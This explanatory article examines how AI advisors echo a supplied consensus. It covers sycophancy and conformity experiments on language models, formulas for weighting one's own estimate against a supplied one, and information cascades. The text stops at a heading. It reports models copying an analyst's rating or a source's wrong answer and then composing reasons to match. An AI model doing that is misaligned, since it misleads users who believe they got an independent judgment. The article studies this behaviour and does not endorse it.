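# When AI advisors echo a supplied consensus instead of judging for themselves

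## What does it mean for an AI advisor to echo a consensus?

An AI advisor echoes a consensus when a user asks for its own estimate and it instead repeats someone else's estimate that it has already been shown. For example, suppose a stock report opens with the analyst's bullish rating of the company, followed by several pages of analysis. A user asks a language model to act as an investor, work through the report logically, and give its own rating of bullish, neutral or bearish. The model answers bullish and adds a paragraph of reasons. *Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) builds a test from 8,868 reports of this kind.

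When a company report opens with an analyst's bullish rating and the model also answers "bullish", it may have reached that answer in at least three ways. It may have judged from the margins, debt and sales figures, and would have given the same answer without the rating. It may have been somewhere between neutral and bullish after its analysis and counted the rating as further evidence, which is sensible, since analysts often know more than they write down. Or it may have copied the rating and composed reasons to match. The user sees the same answer in all three cases, and the model's stated reasons are not much help in telling them apart, because a model that copied the rating can still cite true facts from the report. A user who received a copy has only the analyst's opinion of the company but believes that a second, separate opinion agrees with it.

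The *supplied estimate* is the number, rating or verdict from someone else that the advisor sees before it answers. A supplied estimate that summarises several people's views, such as an average forecast or a market price, is a *consensus*, c. The *blind estimate*, y, is the advisor's answer to the same question without the supplied estimate, and the *exposed estimate*, f, is its answer after seeing it. The truth, z, usually becomes known later, for example when a company publishes its earnings or a biopsy result comes back.

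Suppose analysts on average expect a company to earn $2.00 a share. A model that sees the company's accounts but not this consensus estimates $2.40, and the same model estimates $2.10 when the consensus is in its prompt. It has moved three quarters of the way from its blind estimate to the consensus, and that fraction is the *pull*. The remaining quarter is the model's *own weight*, k, in the formula f = ky + (1 − k)c, where y is the blind estimate, c is the consensus, and f is the estimate made with the consensus in the prompt. Here 0.25 × 2.40 + 0.75 × 2.00 = 2.10. A model that copies the consensus has an own weight of zero. If the blind estimate already equals the consensus, the own weight can't be measured on that question, because every value of k produces the same answer.

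Whether an own weight of a quarter is too low depends on the *efficient weight*, the own weight that would make the exposed estimates as accurate as possible. Economists call it *herding* when an advisor gives its own evidence less than the efficient weight, and *anti-herding* when it gives more. Herding is the measurable form of echoing. Under this definition, an advisor can move nearly all the way to a consensus without herding if the efficient weight is low enough.

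### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

People who ask each other for advice run into the same ambiguity. An *independent impression* is what someone believes about a question before taking into account what others believe about it. It can still draw on other people's reasons, if the person knows them. An *all-things-considered belief* also takes into account what others believe. In the stock report, the pages of analysis give reasons, so a model may use all of them in forming an independent impression. The report's first sentence states only that an analyst rates the company bullish, so it counts only toward an all-things-considered belief.

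The terms come from the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Conformity Questions*, Finney (2008) discussed psychologist Solomon Asch's 1950s experiments, in which a subject judged the length of lines after several confederates had all given the same wrong answer. Finney was dismayed that the subjects conformed so little. He argued that if eight people contradict your senses, the eight are usually right and you ought to go along. Rolf Nelson replied in a comment that there was no accepted term for each person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's. Finney took up the point in *Naming beliefs* (2008), adding that such opinions are arguably more helpful to know, even for people who intend to side with the majority. He asked readers for a name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression".

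Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, recommended keeping "individual impressions" separate from "beliefs" so that a community could use its members' evidence without that evidence becoming circular. According to *Independent impression* (2022), an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, the idea was then little used until 2017. The entry traces the concept from Nelson's comment to a 2021 post by Michael Aird. Grace (2017), in *Impression track records*, gave the example of a friend describing a new project that sounds hopeless to you, although several people who work on similar projects are excited about it. Your impression is that the project will fail, but your belief, which is what you would bet on, is that it will probably succeed. Grace thought it better to track impressions than beliefs, since a track record is meant to show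 how much weight each source deserves.

An old objection is that even a person's own estimate depends on other people's beliefs, and it applies with more force to language models. Robin Hanson, commenting on Salamon and Rayhawk's post, pointed out that evidence varies in how indirect it is and asked where the cutoff should fall. A commenter on Grace's post worried that even a first estimate contains many beliefs picked up from others. A language model has picked up nearly everything from others. Its training text may include years of analysts' opinions on the company in the report, and the analyst who wrote the report chose which facts to include. A blind estimate is therefore independent only in the limited sense that the model made it without seeing one particular supplied estimate. An experimenter can apply this definition by comparing y and f, which measures the effect of that supplied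 estimate alone.

An advisor can fail simply by giving its own impression when the user wanted its all-things-considered view, or the reverse. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) calls these "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered", and works through a case with three people. Adam puts the probability of some claim at 0.8. Beatrice's own view is 0.4, but out of respect for Adam she moves to 0.6 and reports that. Charlie, whose own view is also 0.4, averages 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and arrives at 0.6, whereas the average of the three impressions is about 0.53. He has counted Adam's view one and a half times, and he can't know it because nothing about Beatrice's 0.6 shows that it already includes Adam's view. Beatrice acted reasonably, but she reported her best estimate when Charlie needed her impression.

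An AI advisor makes Beatrice's mistake when it gives an all-things-considered rating to a user who plans to average it with the analyst's. The opposite mistake is to set aside a good consensus in order to sound independent when the user will act on the model's answer alone, since that user wants the most accurate single figure available. The instruction in the stock-report case doesn't make clear which kind of rating is wanted. "Your own investment rating" suggests an impression, but an investor with money at stake would want the belief.

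### Anchoring, sycophancy, conformity and shared training data

Several better-known effects also leave a model's answer close to someone else's, and studies of one often get cited as evidence for another.

*Anchoring* is the tendency of an estimate to shift toward a number that carries no information about the answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) credits the classic account to Tversky and Kahneman, who in 1974 described how an arbitrary starting value pulls later estimates toward it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, pairs of management scenarios that differed only in an irrelevant number. The models' answers shifted strongly toward the number, though there were only five such pairs. Anchoring was the only one of the six human biases in the study that went in the same direction as in humans,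 and longer reasoning did not reduce it.

An irrelevant number should not change an estimate, so any shift it causes is an error. An analyst's forecast does carry information, and moving toward it may improve the estimate. Part of that shift may still be anchoring, because the forecast is also a number on the page. An experimenter could measure how much by presenting the same figure once as a forecast and once as something irrelevant, such as a page count.

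*Sycophancy* is agreeing with a user because the user holds a view, regardless of the evidence. The usual explanation is that developers train models on human approval, and people approve of agreement. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) doubt that the user matters so much. They took multiple-choice questions that four recent models had answered correctly, added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option, and varied the stated source of the endorsement. The models chose the endorsed option far more often when the endorsement came from an expert, a reference work or several agreeing sources than when it came from the user. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. It made little difference whether the models were told that the user would see the answer or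 that only a private grader would.

If that is right, much of what people call sycophancy is echoing in which the user is the source. The line between the two is contested, however. In the same experiments, an unsupported claim moved models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, so it makes some difference that the source is the user. The private-grader result can also be read another way, since a habit that a model learned through training on approval might well persist when nobody is there to approve. The study is still strong evidence against treating low sycophancy as proof of good judgment. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in only 21 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from a credible source, compared with 98 percent for Sonnet 5. Half of the credible source's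 suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had first got wrong, so Opus 5 must have rejected many correct ones.

A cleaner way to isolate the user's influence is to keep the evidence the same and change who presents it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) does this with three conditions. In the first, the user merely states a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. In the second, the model is given a reference note. In the third, the user presents the content of that note as a personal opinion. A well-behaved model resists the bare assertion and accepts the note's content in both of the other conditions.

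*Conformity* in Asch's sense is yielding to a majority. His subjects yielded on about 32 percent of the trials in which the majority gave a wrong answer. Most of the effect disappeared when they wrote their answers down instead of saying them aloud, which suggests that many of them had not changed their minds about the lines. Since Deutsch and Gerard in 1955, psychologists have called this *normative* influence, the wish to fit in, as opposed to *informational* influence, in which people treat others' answers as evidence.

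The usual conformity test for language models is a prompt listing invented earlier participants who all chose the same wrong option. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) used seven. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou ran a more informative test in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). They had six frontier models fill the blank in a sentence a hundred times each. They then had the models choose between pairs of words, a hundred times with no other participants and a hundred times after invented participants had unanimously picked the model's less preferred word. If the model had produced both words when filling the blank, one participant raised its choice of the less preferred word by 22 percentage points, and ten raised it by 49. If the participants chose a word far in meaning from the model's preferred one, even ten had no effect.

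*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports almost no conformity on a perceptual question with an obvious answer. The exception was one model, gpt-oss-120B, which began to conform once the prompt named the experiment. The two findings are compatible. Models keep their answer when it is clear to them and conform when they were already uncertain, which looks more like informational influence than pressure to fit in. It also means that experiments built on easy questions will find little echoing, even though real requests for advice are seldom that easy.

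Conformity overlaps with echoing when the supplied estimate is a consensus. But a model can also echo a single analyst, and a conformity experiment doesn't necessarily show that anyone yielded too much. In Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment, several words fit each blank, so there is no z for measuring how far a model should have moved.

Advisors can also agree when nobody has supplied an estimate. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), none of which saw another's answer or the crowd's. Their *error correlation*, the degree to which two advisors are wrong in the same direction on the same questions, averaged 0.77 on a scale where independent errors score zero. Some of that is arithmetic, since each error is a forecast minus the same outcome, and two forecasters who always said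 50 percent would score 1. But all three models did lean toward "yes", and Spiro names overlapping training data as one likely cause. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) also found that models tend to choose the same wrong answer, especially the more accurate models.

Models can agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same mistake, which is a problem for anyone who collects second opinions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the case of two checkers that wrongly accept 10 percent and 5 percent of false claims. If their errors are independent, they both accept the same false claim 0.5 percent of the time; if the errors overlap completely, this rises to 5 percent. Shared error needs a different remedy from echoing, because withholding the supplied estimate prevents an echo but doesn't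 correct a mistake both models learned.

### What a test has to establish

A test of echoing must show, among other things, that the supplied estimate changed the model's answer. Counting how often the model agrees with the analyst's estimate can't show this, because a model that judges for itself will also agree with a competent analyst most of the time. The tester needs the model's answers to the same question with and without the estimate, and needs many of each, since a language model may give different answers when asked twice. The questions must include some where the model's own answer differs from the estimate. Where the two match, the tester can supply a different estimate and see whether the answer moves toward it.

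Comparing y with f is not enough to establish the other fact, that the estimate changed the answer too much. If the company earns $2.30, the model that moved from $2.40 to $2.10 doubled its error, from 10 cents to 20. If the company earns $2.05, the same move cut the error from 35 cents to 5. Neither outcome settles whether the move was wise. Shapira and colleagues hold that one should judge an update by the support available when the model made it, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. Over hundreds of questions, however, outcomes show how far y and c each tend to fall from z, and whether the two tend to miss in the same direction. Without such a record, a pull of 75 percent could be herding, sound judgment or even too much independence.

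## How far should an advisor move toward an estimate it is given?

How far an advisor should move depends on how accurate the supplied estimate is compared with its own, and on whether the two tend to be wrong together. Someone who knows both can calculate exactly the efficient weight to give the supplied estimate, which in some realistic cases is zero.

### Independent errors

Suppose a model estimates the earnings of many companies without seeing the consensus. Its errors have a standard deviation, σy, of 10 cents a share, and the consensus errors have a standard deviation, σc, of 5 cents. Both sets of errors average zero, and they are independent, so knowing that the consensus was too high for a company doesn't help you predict whether the model was too high.

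The exposed estimate is f = ky + (1 − k)c, so its error is k times the model's error plus (1 − k) times the consensus error. Its variance, which is the standard deviation squared, is therefore

k²σy² + (1 − k)²σc².

A higher own weight lets in more of the model's error and less of the consensus error. The variance is lowest where its slope, 2kσy² − 2(1 − k)σc², equals zero. Solving for k gives the efficient weight:

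h = σc² / (σy² + σc²).

*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) derives the same rule for a person who makes an estimate and then hears someone else's. In terms of *precision*, which is one divided by the variance, h is the precision of the advisor's own evidence divided by the sum of both precisions, or 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2 in this example. The combined estimate has a variance of 20, or a typical error of about 4.5 cents.

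If the blind estimate is $2.40 and the consensus is $2.00, the efficient answer is $2.08. The model in the earlier example answered $2.10, so with these error sizes it should have moved slightly further toward the consensus.

The model's own work reduces the error by only half a cent here, since copying the consensus would have given an error of 5 cents. A plain average of the two estimates would have done worse than copying, with an error of 5.6 cents. Bednarik and Schultze show that averaging beats picking the better estimate only when the larger variance is less than three times the smaller, and here it is four times.

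In practice an advisor has to guess how accurate it is. If this model overrated its precision relative to the consensus by a factor of three, it would give its own estimate a weight of 0.43 and have an error of about 5.2 cents, which is worse than if it had copied the consensus. If it underrated itself by the same factor, its own weight would be 0.08 and its error about 4.7 cents. An advisor that knows it is less accurate than the consensus, but not by how much, should therefore lean toward deferring. According to the experiments that Bednarik and Schultze review, however, people usually give advice too little weight, although they can give it too much when a task seems very hard or they are anxious.

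Economists who use past forecasts to estimate the best weights for combining new ones often get less accurate results than a simple average would give. They call this the forecast combination puzzle, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) proposes a correction that makes many of the failed combinations competitive again. Weights estimated from limited data contain errors, but Bednarik and Schultze think this risk is small with just two estimates, because there is only one weight to learn.

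### Overlapping errors

A model and the analysts behind a consensus have usually read the same company filings, so they will often make the same mistakes. Let ρ be the error correlation between the blind estimate and the consensus. The variance of the exposed estimate then gains a third term, 2k(1 − k)ρσyσc, and the efficient weight becomes

h = (σc² − ρσyσc) / (σy² + σc² − 2ρσyσc).

If the model's error is 10 cents, the consensus's error is 5 cents, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the numerator is 25 − 25 = 0, so the model is most accurate when it copies the consensus exactly.

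| Error correlation ρ | Efficient weight h | Error at the efficient weight | Error of a plain average | Error of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.5 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 4.8 cents | 6.1 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 cents | 6.6 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 0.7 | −0.18 | 4.8 cents | 7.0 cents | 5.0 cents |

At a correlation of 0.5, when the consensus is 3 cents too high, the blind estimate is also 3 cents too high on average. Even though the model never saw the consensus, its blind estimate is in effect the consensus plus noise, so anyone who already has the consensus can learn nothing more about the company's earnings from the blind estimate.

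At a correlation of 0.7, the weight on the model's blind estimate is negative. A consensus that is 3 cents too high goes with a blind estimate about 4.2 cents too high, so a blind estimate above the consensus suggests that the consensus is too high. The best answer is then below the consensus. Few people would trust an estimated correlation enough to act on this.

The advisor's own estimate should get a positive weight only if ρ, the correlation between its errors and those of the consensus, is smaller than σc/σy, the ratio of the consensus's typical error to the advisor's. Spiro found an average error correlation of 0.77 between models. If a model's errors were that strongly correlated with those of the consensus, its own estimate should get a positive weight only if its typical error were less than about 1.3 times that of the consensus.

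Errors that run in opposite directions have the reverse effect. The Economics Network, a British organization that supports economics teaching, gives an example of two forecasts with negatively correlated errors and error variances of 2 and 12. The best combination still gives the much worse forecast a quarter of the weight, and its error variance is only 0.77.

A model that repeats the consensus on every question may therefore be giving the most accurate answers it can, or it may be repeating whatever number it is given. To tell which, a tester has to vary the factors that should affect how much weight the consensus gets, and check whether the model changes how much it defers.

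### What should change the weight

The source's track record is the most direct evidence about σc. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) suggests that it may be the best evidence a non-expert can get, because claims that only an expert can assess now often become easy to check later. Few people can say today whether an eclipse will be visible from Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. A track record can also reveal a constant bias, which the advisor should subtract before applying the formula, because the formula assumes that errors average zero. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

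How far the model should move also depends on how many analysts produced the consensus and whether they worked independently. Averaging four independent and equally good estimates halves the typical error. So a consensus with a typical error of 5 cents could be the average of four independent analysts who each have a typical error of 10 cents, the same as the model. The efficient weight of 0.2 then treats the model's estimate as one of five equally good ones. If three of the analysts had copied the fourth, the consensus could be the same number, but its typical error would be 10 cents and the model's estimate should get half the weight.

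An old estimate deserves less weight than a fresh one. Suppose the consensus had an error of 5 cents when the analysts made it, and news since then has typically changed a company's earnings by 8.7 cents. The variances add up to 100, so the consensus now has an error of 10 cents. A model that has read the news and still has an error of 10 cents, independent of the consensus error, should raise the weight on its own estimate from 0.2 to 0.5.

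Finally, the advisor may have evidence that the source lacked. Such evidence can matter even if it makes the advisor no more accurate, because it lowers the error correlation. A model with an error of 10 cents should get no weight if it has read what the analysts read and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with theirs, but a weight of 0.2 if it reached the same accuracy from separate data on store visits. But people often think they have private evidence when they don't. Lewis, in his defense of epistemic modesty, points out that the experts may already know the supposedly new fact and have dismissed it as weak. He recommends showing it to them and seeing whether they change their minds. A model reading a stock report can seldom do this, and often can't tell whether the analyst left a fact out because they didn't know it or because they thought it was unimportant.

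### The case for deferring to peers and experts

Philosophers have argued over the same question, usually without the variances. *Conciliationism* is the view that you should move toward people who disagree with you if they are as likely as you are to be right. Lewis defends a strong version with a symmetry argument about Adam and Beatrice, who put the probability of some claim at 0.8 and 0.4:

1. Adam and Beatrice have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it.
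2. An outsider who knows this, and knows their two probabilities but nothing else about the claim, should settle on 0.6, because he has no reason to favor either of them.
3. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows. They also know their own reasons, but those reasons have already gone into the 0.8 and the 0.4.
4. So Adam and Beatrice should each move to 0.6 as well.

Philosophers who hold the opposing, *steadfast* view reject the third step. They say that if Beatrice in fact judged the evidence correctly, she has a good reason for her view that the outsider lacks, and she may keep that view. Lewis would answer that Adam feels just as sure of his own reasons. Over thousands of such disagreements, two equally reliable people who split the difference will be more accurate than two who keep their original estimates. That seems right as a claim about accuracy, and it matches the formula,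 in which h is one half if σy and σc are equal and the correlation is below 1. Lewis allows that steadfast philosophers may be defending something else, such as what a person is entitled to believe.

The first step is much harder to establish in practice. Lewis extends the argument to many peers, holding that your own conviction should count for no more than that of any one of them. With four independent analysts who are each as good as the model, the model's own view gets one vote in five, as above. He would defer further to real experts, since they usually know more. He compares a layperson's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, and says that once you have read the clock, the sundial adds practically nothing. To people who dismiss experts as biased, he replies that a flaw in the experts is a reason to trust yourself only if you are free of it, and that even then they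 may have other advantages.

Lewis also concedes that choosing which experts to defer to can require some knowledge of the subject itself. In the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have said that a vastly more powerful explosive was impossible, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Strong modesty also faces the problem that most philosophers who study disagreement reject it, so a modest person ought to defer to them and reject it too. Lewis makes an exception for beliefs about modesty itself and admits that this is inelegant.

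The difficulty of choosing the right experts is not a strong reason against deferring in ordinary cases, such as questions about a company or a patient, where track records exist. It is more serious for an AI advisor, because a prompt usually contains one supplied estimate and little about where it came from.

### Whether one more expert who agrees adds anything

Votes count separately only if the voters are at least partly independent. Goldman asks what a non-expert should make of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. He compares how probable the agreement is if a claim H is true with how probable it is if H is false. For an expert X and a second expert Y who both believe H, this ratio is

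When an advisor learns that X and Y both believe H, it should multiply its prior odds on H by [P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]. The first factor is the strength of the evidence from X's belief, and the second is the strength of the evidence Y's belief adds once X's is known.

The first bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y's agreement adds. A blind follower always agrees with X, whether or not H is true, so the second bracket is 1 and Y adds nothing. The same holds if Y follows X 80 or 40 percent of the time, as long as the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a *non-discriminating reflector*. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y could achieve this by working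 separately or by checking X's reasons for flaws.

In an exam example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence*, you are stuck on a true-or-false question and see that Beth and Chad gave the same answer. Suppose Beth is right five times in six. If Chad copied her, the chance that their shared answer is right stays at 83 percent. If he copied her but then checked the answer, and his checking catches half of her mistakes without changing any correct answers, the chance rises to 91 percent. If he worked separately and is as reliable as Beth, it is 96 percent.

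Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that a non-discriminating follower can add evidence. In the version of his example that Alves and Posselt give in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, several sensible people believe a meteorologist's forecast of a cold day in Porto Alegre. They have no skill at forecasting weather and would have believed any forecast he made. But they know his record and are good at telling reliable meteorologists from unreliable ones, so their trust in him is evidence that he is reliable. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds the argument persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists took their view from a few colleagues, they are well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

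Barnett separates a follower's assessment of a source from the follower's agreement with it. Suppose Chad studies Beth's past work, decides that she is reliable, and plans to copy her. His assessment is a reason to trust Beth's answer, but it would be just as good a reason if he missed the exam. Once you know his assessment, his copied answer adds nothing. More generally, Barnett holds that an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from what you already knew. This applies even to people who have never met. If millions of people judge a chick's sex by the same method and never misapply it, their agreement counts as one opinion.

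This resolves most of the dispute, since Coady's followers add something only for a person who doesn't yet know that they checked the source. It also gives a way to judge a model's agreement. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 98 percent of the credible source's suggestions. Even if it adopted every correct one, it must also have adopted about 96 percent of the wrong ones, so its agreement could raise the odds that a suggestion was right by only about 4 percent.

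### What the client already has

Barnett describes a student, Dawn, who looks at the answers of three reliable friends and adopts the most common one. The friends worked separately, so Dawn may well be more accurate than any of them, and you should choose her answer if you can see only one student's. But her answer adds no information if you have already seen the other three.

An AI advisor's clients differ in the same way. In the example with independent errors, a client who wants one best number should get the combined estimate of $2.08. A client who already holds the consensus should get the blind estimate of $2.40 and some indication of how far to trust it. If that client gets $2.08 and averages it with the consensus, the result is $2.04, which gives the model's evidence half the weight it should have. A client who knows that the model gave its own estimate a weight of 0.2 can recover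 the blind estimate, since (2.08 − 0.8 × 2.00) / 0.2 = 2.40. The client can't do this if the model copied the consensus or gave only a rating such as "bullish".

Everett similarly distinguishes two principles of rational belief, *probability*, which favors all-things-considered beliefs, and *autonomy*, which favors relying on evidence and argument alone. Everett thinks probability tends to serve an individual's short-term interests, while autonomy tends to serve the long-term interests of both individuals and groups. But a model that follows autonomy may still have nothing to offer a client who holds the consensus. With an error correlation of 0.5, the blind estimate of $2.40 doesn't help that client either, and the model should say it has nothing to add.

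## Why can better individual estimates produce a worse group estimate?

An advisor who moves toward a consensus usually makes its own estimate more accurate, but that estimate then contains less of the advisor's own evidence. This doesn't hurt a client who consults only one advisor, but a client who averages many advisors' answers can lose most of what the advisors knew, because the average consists largely of the same consensus counted repeatedly. Economists call this kind of harm an *externality* because it falls on someone other than the person whose choice causes it.

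### Twenty advisors who see the same consensus

Suppose 20 advisors estimate a company's earnings. As in the earlier example, the error size is 10 cents for each advisor working blind and 5 cents for the consensus, and all the errors are independent. Every advisor gives its own blind estimate the efficient weight of 0.2, so each exposed estimate again errs by about 4.5 cents. The advisor's own error contributes 4 of the exposed estimate's error variance of 20, and the consensus error contributes the other 16.

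When the client averages the 20 estimates, the advisors' own errors mostly cancel, and their part of the variance falls from 4 to 0.2. The consensus error is the same in all 20 estimates, so its part stays at 16. The average therefore has a variance of 16.2 and errs by about 4.0 cents. If the advisors had never seen the consensus, each would have erred by 10 cents, but their average would have had a variance of 100/20 = 5 and an error of about 2.2 cents. The client could then have added the consensus at the end, with a sixth of the total weight, and reduced the error to about 2.0 cents.

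| Own weight of every advisor | Typical error of each advisor | Typical error of their average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (all copy the consensus) | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| 0.2 (best for each advisor) | 4.5 cents | 4.0 cents |
| 0.5 | 5.6 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 0.83 (best for the average) | 8.4 cents | 2.0 cents |
| 1 (all answer blind) | 10.0 cents | 2.2 cents |

The weight on an advisor's own evidence that is best for the average is more than four times the weight that is best for each advisor. An advisor judged on its own accuracy would not choose 0.83, because its typical error would nearly double. The advisors in the example are not herding, so training them to weigh evidence better would not help the client. An advisor that overrates its own evidence would help the client, even though it is a worse advisor to consult alone.

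Deferring does less harm in small groups. With five or fewer advisors, the average of deferring estimates is more accurate than the average of blind ones, because so few errors of 10 cents don't cancel well enough to beat a good consensus. With six advisors, the two averages are equally accurate. But even with only two advisors, a client does better by collecting blind estimates and adding the consensus afterward than by averaging deferring estimates.

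As with a single advisor, a client can correct for the deference if they know how much weight the advisors give their own estimates. Suppose that weight is one-fifth, the consensus is $2.00, and the 20 exposed estimates average $2.04. The blind estimates must then have averaged $2.20, and the best combined estimate is about $2.17. The 4-cent gap is stronger evidence than it looks because it reflects a 20-cent gap between the blind estimates and the consensus. In practice, the client rarely knows the weight, and it may differ between advisors.

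### The effective number of opinions

The loss can also be expressed as a number of advisors. If n advisors are equally accurate, with error variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The average of m independent advisors with the same individual accuracy would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of opinions*:

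m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses this formula for panels of AI judges, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) uses it for committees whose members share biases. In the example, any two deferring advisors share 16 of their 20 units of variance, so ρ = 0.8. The 20 advisors are therefore equivalent to 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent advisors.

Adding more deferring advisors hardly helps, because their effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here. A thousand of them would still err by 4.0 cents on average, compared with 0.3 cents for a thousand blind advisors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and derived limits on their combined value.

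A low effective number doesn't prove that the advisors should have answered blind, because it is relative to independent advisors of the same individual accuracy, and deferring has improved that accuracy. The average of the 20 deferring advisors is as accurate as that of 1.2 independent advisors with an error of 4.5 cents each, while the 20 blind advisors count as 20 with an error of 10 cents each. In a group of five, deferring advisors also have an effective number of about 1.2, but their average is more accurate than that of five blind advisors.

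Withholding the consensus removes the correlation in this example, but advisors who don't see the consensus can still make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language-model judges counted as only about 2.2 independent ones.

### Information cascades

A group can lose still more evidence when its members answer in turn and share only their conclusions. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describe this effect in independently developed models. In both, people choose one after another, and each sees the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

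Suppose reviewers decide one after another whether to approve a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has private evidence that points to the right verdict 60 percent of the time.

1. The first reviewer has nothing else to go on and follows her own evidence.
2. The second reviewer can tell from her verdict what her evidence was. If his evidence agrees, he gives the same verdict. If it disagrees, the two pieces cancel, and he follows his own.
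3. If the first two verdicts agree, the third reviewer knows that both had evidence for them. Even if her own evidence points the other way, it is outnumbered two to one, so she agrees as well.
4. The fourth reviewer sees three matching verdicts but knows that the third would have been the same whatever the evidence. He is in exactly the third reviewer's position and also agrees, as does everyone after him.

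Bikhchandani and his coauthors call this an *informational cascade*, in which each person's choice no longer depends on their own evidence. The first two reviewers are both wrong 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time, and everyone after them repeats the mistake. They are both right 36 percent of the time. In the other 48 percent they disagree, their evidence cancels, and the third reviewer decides as if they were first. In a long enough line, a wrong cascade forms about 31 percent of the time and a correct one about 69 percent.

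That 69 percent is how confident one should be after two agreeing pieces of evidence, and a hundred matching verdicts here justify no more confidence. If 100 reviewers had voted without seeing one another's verdicts, the majority would have been right about 98 percent of the time.

The numbers depend on what people do when the evidence is tied. In their 1992 model, Bikhchandani and colleagues assume that a tied person flips a coin, so the second person sometimes matches the first only by chance. This raises the chance of a wrong cascade after two people from 16 to 28 percent, and in the long run to about 37 percent. People late in the line are right 63 percent of the time, barely better than the 60 percent they would get by ignoring everyone else.

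People in these models reason correctly and don't care about fitting in. Banerjee gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighboring restaurants, A and B, when general opinion very slightly favors A. Ninety-nine of them have private evidence for B, but the one with evidence for A happens to choose first. The second person's evidence cancels the first person's, so she goes by general opinion and picks A. She would have picked A whatever her own evidence was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice, and all 100 end up at A. If she had followed her own evidence and gone to B, the third person would have followed her, and so would everyone else. Banerjee calls the harm she does to the others by ignoring her evidence the *herd externality*. He shows that people who didn't yet know their place in line might all agree to prevent the first few from seeing earlier choices.

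Putting a better advisor first can make the group's judgment worse. If the first person's evidence is even slightly more reliable than everyone else's, the second person should defer to the first, and so should everyone after them, so the group's judgment depends on one person's evidence. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), notes that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which limited the senior judges' influence on the rest.

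Cascades are also fragile. The agreement of thousands may rest on the evidence of two people, so one new piece of public evidence can be enough to make people consult their own evidence again. An incorrect verdict can therefore take little evidence to overturn, provided someone looks for it and isn't put off by how many people already agree.

### Why cascades are milder with numbers

A verdict of "approve" looks the same whether the reviewer had strong evidence for it or suppressed some evidence against it. An earnings estimate can show the difference. Suppose earlier forecasters have settled on $2.00 and the next one has evidence for $1.80. If she gives her evidence an own weight of 0.1, she answers $1.98, and anyone who knows that weight can work out the $1.80. As long as the own weight stays above zero, each new estimate adds to the group's information. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude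 in their survey that cascades don't arise when people can choose from a continuous range and small changes in their evidence change their answers.

A continuous range of answers doesn't always stop people from copying each other. In Banerjee's formal model, people choose a point on a line but are paid only if they hit the exact right point, so they do better to copy an earlier choice precisely than to shift slightly toward their own evidence. A finer scale may not help much either. In one case the survey describes, people's evidence is right only 51 percent of the time, and they lose more the further their answer is from the truth. Going from three possible answers to 49 made the group no more accurate, because people still settled immediately on or near the middle of the scale. Even a group that eventually reaches the truth may get there very slowly.

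Ratings such as bullish, neutral and bearish are at the coarse end of this range. If a model's own analysis moves it from very bullish to barely bullish, its rating stays the same and the next reader can't see the change. Forecasts in dollars and cents avoid that problem, but they can still produce a poor average, as the example of the 20 advisors shows. A client who simply averages the forecasts doesn't work backward to the evidence behind each one.

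### The Estimize study

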